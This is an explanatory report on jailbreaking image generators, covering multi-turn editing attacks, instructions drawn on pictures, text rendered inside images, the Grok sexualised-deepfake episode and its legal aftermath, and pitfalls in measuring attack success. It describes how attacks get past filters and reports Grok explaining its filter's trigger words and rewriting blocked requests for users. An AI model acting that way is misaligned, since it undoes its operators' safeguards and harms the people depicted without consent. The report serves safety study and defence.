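The forbidden-picture rate was 1.41% for Flare, the faster version of Images 2.5, and 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference from 2.0 was not statistically significant for either version of 2.5, so the test does not show that the newer safeguards let fewer forbidden pictures through. These rates cannot be compared with those from 2025, because OpenAI used different prompts and a different measure. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6, so the figures for 2.5 describe an older version.

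Images 2.5 also marks its pictures with C2PA metadata, a record of origin attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, but a watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. Neither mark prevents a jailbreak. But when the sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in 2024, nobody outside the companies could establish which generator had made them, and a surviving watermark might have helped.

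### Requests spread over several turns

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) points out that most image services let users generate a picture from a description or upload one and edit it. The attack combines these features to split a request that the service would refuse into smaller ones, starting with a harmless picture and changing it step by step. On the dog-free service, a user might ask for a cat, then for a longer muzzle, drooping ears and a wagging tail. A filter that checks each message separately would block none of them.

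The researchers tested the attack on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with nine kinds of forbidden content. It got past the safeguards in more than 60% of cases, compared with 14% for other jailbreak methods. These results date from before ChatGPT had native image generation, when GPT-4o still sent text prompts to DALL·E 3. They also show a weakness in the output checks of the time, which missed forbidden content even though all of it was in the final picture, however many messages it took to produce.

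The proposed defence, Think Twice Prompting, has the model describe the picture it is about to make and judge whether it is safe. In the cat example, the model would describe an animal with a long muzzle, drooping ears and a wagging tail, and would probably recognise it as a dog. The paper reports that this stopped more than 95% of the attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to make the description sound harmless, so the rate may be lower in practice.

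Indirect requests seem to have remained a problem in 2026. According to CybersecAsia, the BBC reported on an investigation in which slight changes to a humorous prompt led ChatGPT's image generator to produce violent and sexualised pictures that the prompt had not explicitly requested. This second-hand account covers only selected examples, so it does not show how often such prompts work.

### Instructions drawn on the picture

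Modern editors can follow instructions drawn on a picture. A user can circle an empty patch of grass, draw an arrow to it and write what should appear there. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this feature to attack editors by putting the whole instruction in the picture and leaving the text field empty, so a text filter had nothing to check.

One study tested seven editing models on a new benchmark of 1,054 marked pictures in 15 categories, such as tampering with evidence and removing copyright marks. Its "attack success rate" counts every attempt that gets past the safeguards, so it is a bypass rate. A stricter measure counts only valid edits that the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. On the full benchmark, the bypass rate was 80.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. On the stricter measure,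 the rates were 70.6% and 52.0%, respectively.

These rates alone do not show that drawn instructions are more dangerous than typed ones, so Hou and colleagues gave four commercial models the same requests in both forms, using a fifth of the benchmark.

| Model | Bypass rate, typed | Bypass rate, drawn | Seriously harmful edit, typed | Seriously harmful edit, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 42.0% | 54.1% |
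| Nano Banana Pro | 48.8% | 84.4% | 44.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 88.8% | 96.1% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 93.2% | 93.7% | 86.3% | 84.9% |

Drawing the instruction instead of typing it helped attackers most against the two models with stronger safeguards. For GPT Image 1.5, it raised the bypass rate by 25 percentage points but the rate of seriously harmful edits by only 12. Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 already accepted most typed requests and sometimes misread the drawings, so drawing did not increase harmful results. Even typed requests got past the two stronger models nearly half the time.

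The two stronger models, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, had different weaknesses. Drawn requests for copyright tampering got past GPT Image 1.5 95.7% of the time and Nano Banana Pro 41.3% of the time. Every request in the aversive manipulation category got past Nano Banana Pro, but only 42.1% led to a seriously harmful edit.

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, belongs to the same family as Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image), but this probably did not distort the results much. In a sample of edits, human evaluators classed 75.1% as seriously harmful and the judge classed 75.0%.

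Hou and colleagues also tested a defence on a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit. The editor uses a vision-language model to interpret the picture and the text. The defence has this model also predict, in words, whether the edited picture will be safe, legal and appropriate. This takes little extra time because it reuses the computation from interpreting the request. The bypass rate fell from 100% to 66.9%, and the rate of seriously harmful edits fell from 90.3% to 61.7%. The defence was least effective against fabricated information, which the model cannot recognise without knowing the facts.

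In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, the defence detected 75% of the attacks when the model reasoned before answering and about half when it did not. The 75% figure is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the defence stopped only a third of the attacks. At either rate, an operator would need other safeguards.

### Harmful writing inside a harmless scene

Newer generators can render whole paragraphs of readable text, where DALL-E 2 drew gibberish, so a picture can now do harm through the text it contains. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack that produces such a picture an inscriptive jailbreak. Suppose the dog-free service also bans written advice on training dogs. A user might ask for a photograph of a classroom lesson on pets with a full whiteboard. The whiteboard may explain how to teach a dog to sit, even though the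 picture shows no dog.

In this attack, the generator itself composes the forbidden text that appears in the image. The prompt describes a setting and the text's purpose but does not quote the text, so a prompt filter cannot find it. An image checker trained to recognise nudity or blood will also pass the image, because the scene is an ordinary room.

The attack program, ETCH, builds the prompt in three parts: a harmless context, a scene with surfaces that would naturally carry text, and directions for the writing. A vision-language model examines each result and selects the part to revise. For example, it revises the writing directions if the text is unreadable and the context if the request is refused. The attacker has black-box access and a limited number of queries.

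Across seven generators and two sets of requests, ETCH succeeded 65.57% of the time on average and 91% in the best case. The strongest earlier attack averaged 35.43%. The comparison favours ETCH because the earlier attacks were designed to produce forbidden scenes, for which a rough likeness is enough, while a page of instructions with a few wrong words may be useless.

Ying and colleagues call for safeguards that take writing into account. An operator could extract the text from each finished picture and pass it to the kind of filter that checks a chatbot's answers. If R reads the text in a picture, the service would also block the picture when

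F(R(G(x))) = 1

This would catch the dog-training advice even though the prompt never contained it. Reading every picture would take extra work, and the filter would need context to distinguish a fraudulent letter from a poster warning about one.

OpenAI gave both versions of Images 2.5 questions from its biological and cybersecurity tests and had them write their reasoning and final answers inside a picture. Neither version reached the threshold for high capability in either field. OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it would use for a highly capable model, and found that its image monitor performed about as well as its similar systems for text.

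### Does understanding context make a generator safer?

An assistant that follows a conversation can recognise intentions that are not apparent from a single prompt. If a user says that he wants to humiliate a colleague and then uploads her photograph with an innocent-looking request, only a safeguard that considers the earlier messages can connect the two. Context should also prevent some mistakes, such as blocking a request for a picture of a hot dog stand.

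The published tests give only modest support to this view. In the GPT-4o tests, the assistant could see the conversation, and its refusals reduced violations but also blocked many more permitted requests. The assistant seems to have become more cautious without getting much better at distinguishing permitted requests from prohibited ones. These tests used OpenAI's first version, and the company has since changed both its first check and its monitor.

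The evidence for greater exposure is stronger, because the newer attacks depend on abilities that older generators lacked. An editor must be able to interpret an arrow to carry out a drawn instruction, and to produce legible text to write a fraudulent letter. These abilities are still incomplete. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing methods on 1,000 tasks that required reasoning, for example about cause and effect or a sequence of edits. The best method, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, completed only 56.6% correctly. As editors improve, they will probably follow more of the indirect instructions that now fail.

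Companies are also making such instructions more common. Images 2.6 brought image markup from ChatGPT to the API, according to Mediasat, so other developers can build it into their products. Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here* reports that the new version keeps characters and other details more consistent over several rounds of editing. These changes help ordinary users but could also help someone split a forbidden request across marks and messages.

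Understanding context therefore seems to make a generator more vulnerable by default. It becomes safer only if its safeguards receive the same information and interpret it at least as well as the generator does. Li and colleagues described this gap between what generators and safeguards understand for text prompts in *Mind the Gap*, and conversation and pictures create more opportunities for it. Think Twice Prompting and the defence by Hou and colleagues both try to close the gap by having the model that interprets a request also judge the likely result. OpenAI's monitor checks all text and pictures sent to the image tool, but the company does not say whether this always includes the earlier conversation.

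OpenAI's published rates also don't establish how well the newer safeguards handle these attacks, because the company groups jailbreak attempts and image-based requests with religious satire and compromising pictures of real people. Sunburst showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of prompts in this mixed category. Separate rates for typed, drawn and multi-turn versions of the same requests would show whether the monitor can detect forbidden requests in every form the generator can act on.

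## Grok and the legal response, 2024 to 2026

In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women and asking xAI's chatbot Grok to change what the women were wearing. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. This is probably the largest recorded misuse of a hosted image editor. A plain request was often enough, so most users needed no special technique. The 4chan users who circulated the Taylor Swift images in 2024, by contrast, had traded wordings to get past filters.

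Elon Musk's company xAI owned X. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence that October, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*.

### Before the editing feature

When Grok gained image generation in August 2024, it mostly lacked safeguards for pictures of public figures. The Verge reported at the time that it drew politicians and celebrities in scenes that other companies' services refused to depict.

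In May 2025, 404 Media reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs posted on X. Grok replied publicly with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. It may have been blocking full nudity, but it did not require the women's consent.

That summer, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and short-video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. Sixteen advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. The groups objected that the mode let users make nude videos of celebrities and private citizens.

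Musk later wrote that, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones (post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). This rule is hard to enforce by inspecting the finished picture. A checker can compare faces with those of known celebrities, but a realistic picture of a private person looks much like one of somebody who doesn't exist. An uploaded photograph is a better clue, because it probably shows a real person.

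Plaintiffs in a proposed California class action allege that Grok's "Spicy Mode" almost always showed a woman topless, even if the user had not asked for nudity (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). If so, the protection for real people was very weak, and users could get a forbidden picture without trying to bypass any safeguards.

### The flood on X

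According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*, Grok's image tools opened to all users in December 2025. A user could now take a picture from a stranger's post, have Grok alter it, and share the result on the same network.

Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted about 14 times as many in the next nine. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

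Grok had no effective safeguard against requests to put someone in a bikini. X's written policy was "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity, but a bikini picture is not nude, and the company did not announce a ban on such edits of real people until mid-January.

Grok's separate website and app produced much more graphic material, according to Wired. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined about 800 items recovered from them and judged that almost 10% were sexual material involving people who looked very young. These items had reached the open web, so the percentage may not apply to everything Grok generated.

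### The estimate of 23,338 images

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account made between 29 December and 8 January. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* reports that the CCDH found 101 realistic, sexualised images that appeared to depict children. Scaling up gives

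(101 / 20,000) × 4,621,335 = 23,338

A different random sample would have given a somewhat different count. For a share p in a sample of n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0005

Extending 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. That range is too wide for the last three digits of 23,338 to be meaningful, so "about 23,000" is a fair summary.

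This interval accounts only for sampling error. The CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and even rare mistakes matter when the category is small. If the analysis had wrongly included 0.1% of the images outside the category, about 20 of the 101 would be errors, and the estimate would fall to about 18,700. Correcting for images that the analysis missed would raise the estimate.

The CCDH's broader estimate of 3 million has a much smaller sampling error. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 31,000 images either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more. The CCDH counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid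 meant to look sexual, so many of the 3 million may be bikini pictures.

Other counts used different definitions. The New York Times counted only women and got 41%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. That 2% includes images that were not sexualised, so it doesn't contradict the CCDH's 0.5%.

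None of these studies could determine how many of the images were illegal. The CCDH did not know whether the people depicted had consented, or whether the original photographs were already sexualised. Its researchers judged age by appearance. The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of how many images looked like sexualised pictures of children, and no one has verified how many show real children or meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

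Removal was slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still public in posts on X. Others remained available at their own web addresses after X had removed the posts that contained them.

### What xAI restricted, and what still worked

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but the paywall did not filter images by content. The Verge found that everyone could still use a separate editing button on X, as well as Grok's website and app.

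On 14 January, X announced that it was banning all users, including paying ones, from using Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban did not cover the app or website. xAI said it had blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", so the protection could depend on the user's location.

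When Reuters tested Grok in early February, Grok still generated sexualised pictures of people even when the user explicitly warned that the subjects had not consented, NDTV reports. Such a warning makes a request easier to recognise as forbidden, so this was a severe failure of the safeguard. By 19 March, xAI had also put image generation on the app and website behind a subscription. Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

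Virginia's investigators used a test account shortly before the state sued in November. They allege that Grok sometimes blocked an edit but carried out nearly the same instruction when they worded it differently. When they asked why it had blocked a request, Grok named the words that had triggered the filter, wrote a new prompt, and ran it when they asked.

If this is accurate, Grok had a safeguard by then, and investigators used Grok's replies to bypass it. Attackers using a method such as MIND have to infer what triggers a filter from many responses, but Grok's replies identified the triggering words. Operators can prevent this by keeping the filter's reasons out of the assistant's context and having the assistant refuse to reword blocked requests.

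These tests used different prompts and different parts of the product, so they can't show how much the safeguards improved during the year.

### The company's account

X's safety team responded to the state lawsuits in a 23 November post, writing that people who made such material had deliberately violated the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards. The team also promised to keep adjusting its protections "as these abusers change tactics", according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. The company told Gantert that automated systems now screen every prompt before generation and every image afterwards.

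Filter workarounds do not explain the large number of images in early January, when users made ordinary requests in public and Grok's own account posted the results. Some users surely did look for ways around the filters, particularly to make explicit images. Screening every prompt and image also does not guarantee that the screening works well.

Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The CCDH's 101 images do not by themselves disprove his claim, because its definition included children in underwear or swimwear.

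xAI is also suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Such suits may deter some users, but they don't block further requests. In July, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law on such AI tools. The law allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

### Blocks and investigations

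Several governments acted within weeks. Three Asian countries cut off access to Grok, which was quick but brief.

| Country | Blocked or suspended Grok | Restored access |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January |

Malaysia lifted its block after X added safety measures, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Both decisions came before the Reuters test.

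In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. By October, it had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision. Ofcom has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and what X did with the reports. These questions concern X as a platform, so a finding on them might reveal little about Grok's filters.

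CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that SpaceX's AI division has stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the standalone Grok service. Britain's data protection regulator is also investigating X and xAI.

The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January and appears not to have decided the case. In France, prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of an inquiry that began with X's algorithms and grew to include sexual deepfakes. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April, and the prosecutors said the investigation would continue without him. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

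California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Nine days later, a coalition of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. Its demands included letting every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Such a setting would protect people who know about it without requiring a filter to classify the picture, but it would not help someone whose photograph a stranger had saved and uploaded again.

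### The lawsuits

More than a dozen people have sued over images they say Grok made of them as adults or as children. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June. The company told Asato that obviously fictitious AI content cannot breach a person's right to privacy. In September, a judge refused to move the California class action to Texas or put it on hold.

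Baltimore sued the companies in March under its consumer protection ordinance, seeking civil penalties and an injunction (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). The city argues that they misleadingly promoted Grok as a safe assistant for everyday use (Insurance Journal, 2026).

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They filed separate cases in their own courts against SpaceX, X and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies. Both states allege under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with such poor safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. By early December, no court had ruled on the allegations.

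Virginia's complaint contains the more detailed account of how the safeguards came to be weak. Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* lists these allegations, among others:

- Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the content limits on Grok Imagine because xAI was behind its competitors.
- xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the tool's release.
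- The January paywall raised X's revenue from mobile purchases by 18% in a day.
- In late 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house, but over 90% initially lacked the user and location data that police needed.

Jones, Virginia's attorney general, summed up the case: "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". To prove this, he would need evidence that the companies intended it, such as internal messages. The claim that they misled consumers may be easier to prove, because a court can compare their public promises with Grok's behaviour at the time.

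Virginia is seeking an injunction, refunds for consumers, the companies' gains from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each, according to Popular AI. The total penalties depend on what the courts count as one violation. If Virginia proved 1,000 wilful violations, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million, which is little for a company of this size, so an injunction could matter more.

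Consumer law also gives operators an incentive to promise less about their safeguards, because doing so makes them harder to accuse of misleading anyone. Oregon's claim about offering an unsafe tool would partly address this problem if the court accepts it.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which include AI images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones.

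The Act also requires platforms that mainly host users' content to set up a removal process by 19 May 2026. The depicted person, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

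X has to comply with the removal duty because it is a social network. The standalone Grok app may be exempt if its main purpose is to generate pictures rather than host a forum. The duty begins only when someone sends a valid request, so it does not protect a victim who never sees the image.

Most of the bikini pictures would probably not qualify as intimate images, because the Act's definition requires nudity, sexually explicit conduct or certain depictions of sexual fluids. The removal duty also does not require the operator of a generator to filter prompts, inspect images or refuse to edit photographs of strangers, so an operator with no safeguards could still meet the 48-hour deadline.

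The criminal provision is harder to apply to Grok. A person who uploads a forged nude has clearly published it, but when Grok's account replies to a request with one, the company's own software posts the image. Prosecutors would still have to show that someone knowingly published it, which may be difficult if no employee saw it.

### The EU prohibition

The European Union added the creation of such images to the practices banned by its AI Act. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and its bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

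The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. Its prohibitions cover selling or supplying a system as well as using one, so authorities do not have to wait for a victim to report an image. A company that violates these prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Services built to undress people must remove that function or leave the EU market. The operator of a general-purpose generator has a harder task, because people can misuse almost any capable image editor and no known safeguard stops every attempt. Much will depend on how regulators and courts judge its precautions. A ban in the terms of service is unlikely to satisfy them if plain requests still produce the banned images. The operator will need tests showing how often its safeguards fail, including on edits of uploaded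 photographs and on requests reworded after a refusal.

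## Measuring attack success, 2022 to 2026

Operators that have to prove their safeguards work need to know how often attacks succeed, but published success rates vary widely. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang et al., 2024) reported that its jumbled strings succeeded for 83.37% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The benchmark *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng et al., ICCV 2025) measured 4.75% on the same generator. Both figures may be correct, because the two papers used different prompts, filters and judges.

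### What counts as a success

Suppose an attacker wants the dog-free service to draw a dog on a beach. If the service accepts the reworded prompt but draws an empty beach, the attempt counts only toward the bypass rate. If it draws a dog in a kitchen, the picture contains the forbidden content but does not match the request. A picture of a dog on a beach meets all three tests.

The right test depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The operator has banned all dogs, so its safeguards failed when they allowed the dog in the kitchen. Someone estimating how easily an attacker could fake a particular politician also needs to know whether the picture shows that politician.

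Jin and colleagues define a jailbreak as successful if it passes both the prompt filter and the image checker and produces an image that is harmful, according to the judge, and matches the original request. However, their reported attack success rate (ASR) omits the last condition, which they report separately. For MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% of the images matched the request.

### More images, more successes

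Suppose an attack works on 20% of images and the images are independent. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, its ASR-4 is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows two images per prompt, Mustafa and colleagues allow four, and JANUS allows eight. An attack that works on 20% of images would score 36%, 59% and 83% under these rules.

Images generated from the same prompt are rarely independent. In one pipeline that Li and colleagues tested for *Mind the Gap*, 75% of prompts passed the filter and 43% produced an unsafe image on the first try. If every prompt that passed had the same chance of producing an unsafe image on each try, the ASR-4 would have been about 73%, but it was 50%. Evidently, some prompts work almost every time and others almost never. The formula therefore can't convert an ASR-4 into an ASR-1, so papers should report both.

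### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose 5% of images really contain a dog. The judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the measured rate is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

The measured 14% is almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged images are false alarms. If s is the share of violations the judge catches and f is the share of harmless images it flags, a researcher can correct the measured rate m:

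true rate = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The same judge would report a true success rate of 80% as 74%, so it makes strong and weak attacks look more alike than they are.

False positives inflate the measured success rate most when a test generates several images and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. With this judge's 10% false positive rate, and assuming its errors are independent, an attack that never produced a dog would still have an ASR-4 of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%.

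The correction works only if s and f are measured on images like the ones in the test. If the judge's false-alarm rate were really 12%, the corrected success rate would be 2.6% instead of 5%. The sample also has to be large. With 100 images, the 95% margin of error around the corrected 5% is about 8.5 percentage points either way, so the test could not rule out a true success rate of zero.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

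Jin and colleagues tested several image classifiers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful generated images that people had labelled. They tested the classifiers as safeguards, but researchers also use many of them to judge whether attacks succeed. The last column applies the measured error rates to a hypothetical attack that truly succeeds on 30% of images.

| Judge | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged | Rate it would report |
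|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | 28.0% |
| Multi-headed classifier (MHSC) | 53.5% | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Azure's image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

A developer who chose the last judge could present a badly broken generator as almost secure. The tools may still be useful for some jobs despite their low scores, because Jin and colleagues drew their harmful images from prompts on many subjects, including disinformation and copyright, which general moderation tools may not be designed to detect.

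A judge's errors also depend heavily on the subject of the image. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Q16 recognised 88.5% of bloody images but only 10.5% of explicit sexual ones. A CLIP-based detector of sexual content recognised 2.2% of the bloody images and 97.8% of the sexual ones. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, so it cannot judge violence, and its count of nude images depends on which body parts the researchers include.

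Vision-language models cover more subjects, but their accuracy depends on their instructions. A small open model recognised 71.0% of harmful images when Zhang and colleagues gave it general definitions of each category, and 91.8% when they told it which forbidden details to look for in each picture. They tested only harmful images, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Classifiers usually do best on the data their developers collected. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that the multi-headed classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on its own dataset and 0.50 on *UnsafeBench*. A judge's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a new generator's output.

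Human judgment is the usual standard, although people also disagree. For *T2ISafety*, two annotators labelled each image, and a third joined when they disagreed about its safety or category. Jin and colleagues had people check the successes that GPT-4o reported, and they confirmed most of them. But the human-verified rate never exceeded GPT-4o's in 35 comparisons, so people probably reviewed only the images GPT-4o had flagged, which would remove false alarms but not find violations it had missed.

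The judge should also be a different program from the image checker under test. Otherwise any picture that passed the checker would also pass the judge, and the measured attack success rate would be zero.

### I2P's labels

Many tests of safeguards use I2P, the prompt set from Schramowski and colleagues. Human annotators who relabeled it for Jin and colleagues classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant. They assigned another 35.1% to copyright, a category missing from the original labels. Only 2.6% remained under sexual content, down from 17.7%.

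Harmless prompts in a test set can distort an attack's success rate. If an attack works on half of the prompts for forbidden content, but 36% of the test set is harmless, its measured success rate will be only 32%. A defence tested on the same set will also look stronger than it is, because more than a third of the prompts contain nothing to block.

Some of the disagreement may arise because Schramowski and colleagues wanted prompts that lead to unsafe images despite innocent wording, and a person judging the wording could reasonably call such a prompt safe. I2P is therefore still useful for testing whether a generator adds forbidden content by itself, but less suitable for measuring how well a filter recognises forbidden requests.

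### JailbreakDiffBench

Jin and colleagues built their own prompt set from I2P, 4chan, Civitai and other sources. Human reviewers kept 3,750 of 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts. They also included 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 2,000 MMA-Diffusion strings, some with the non-dictionary words removed.

The table shows how some of the prompt filters performed on the full set, counting the MMA-Diffusion strings as harmful.

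| Prompt filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google's text moderation | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o caught more of the harmful prompts than any other filter tested, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 61.8%. A filter that blocked nothing would have scored 63.5%, because 10,000 of the 15,750 prompts are harmless. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to compare filters.

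To compare attacks, Jin and colleagues used 400 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt filter, the multi-headed classifier as the image checker and GPT-4o as the judge. These are averages over the seven generators in their results:

| Attack | Bypass rate | Images matching the request | ASR | ASR verified by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.7% | 38.0% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 55.7% | 37.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
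| MMA-Diffusion | 4.8% | 56.6% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| PGJ | 50.9% | 42.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.6% | 26.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Divide-and-Conquer has the highest bypass rate, about seven times SneakyPrompt's, but SneakyPrompt has a slightly higher attack success rate. That difference is about five prompts out of 400, too few to establish which attack is better.

The ASR column is a safer basis for comparison than the bypass rates, because the two are equal on every generator for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. Either every prompt that passed the filter produced a harmful image, or bypasses were counted differently for these attacks.

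### Newer benchmarks that disagree

*T2ISafety* covers fairness and privacy as well as harmful content. It contains about 70,000 prompts and 68,000 labelled images, and uses 2,669 of the prompts to test generators. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, each with a description of the forbidden details that the resulting image should contain.

Zhang and colleagues ran several prompt sets on the same eight generators with the same detectors. On average, 32.0% of images from I2P prompts were unsafe, compared with 51.2% for T2ISafety and 74.1% for T2I-RiskyPrompt. The choice of benchmark alone can therefore more than double a generator's measured rate of unsafe images.

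The rate for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* is high partly because Zhang and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended content. This makes the benchmark efficient for testing defences, since nearly every prompt produces content that a defence should block. It also means that the rates do not estimate how often ordinary users would see forbidden images.

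The selection of prompts may also affect how generators rank. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry greater risks. Stable Diffusion 3 produced at least one unsafe image out of two for 92.3% of prompts, compared with 79.0% for version 1.4. But Stable Diffusion 3 had been used to help select the prompts. In *T2ISafety*'s tests for harmful content, its images were safe slightly more often than version 1.4's (60.0% against 56.8%).

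The benchmark results conflict even more clearly for PixArt-α, another open generator. *T2ISafety* (Li and colleagues) singled it out as prone to sexual content, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had the lowest rate for explicit sexual prompts, 20.8%. The two teams used different prompts, definitions and judges, so neither result settles how safe the model is.

### What else a test should report

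A hosted product can change overnight, so a test report needs to include the exact product, model version and test dates. It also needs to include the query budget, with refused requests counted. The video attack TempQ-Jail, for example, succeeded much more often with ten queries than with five.

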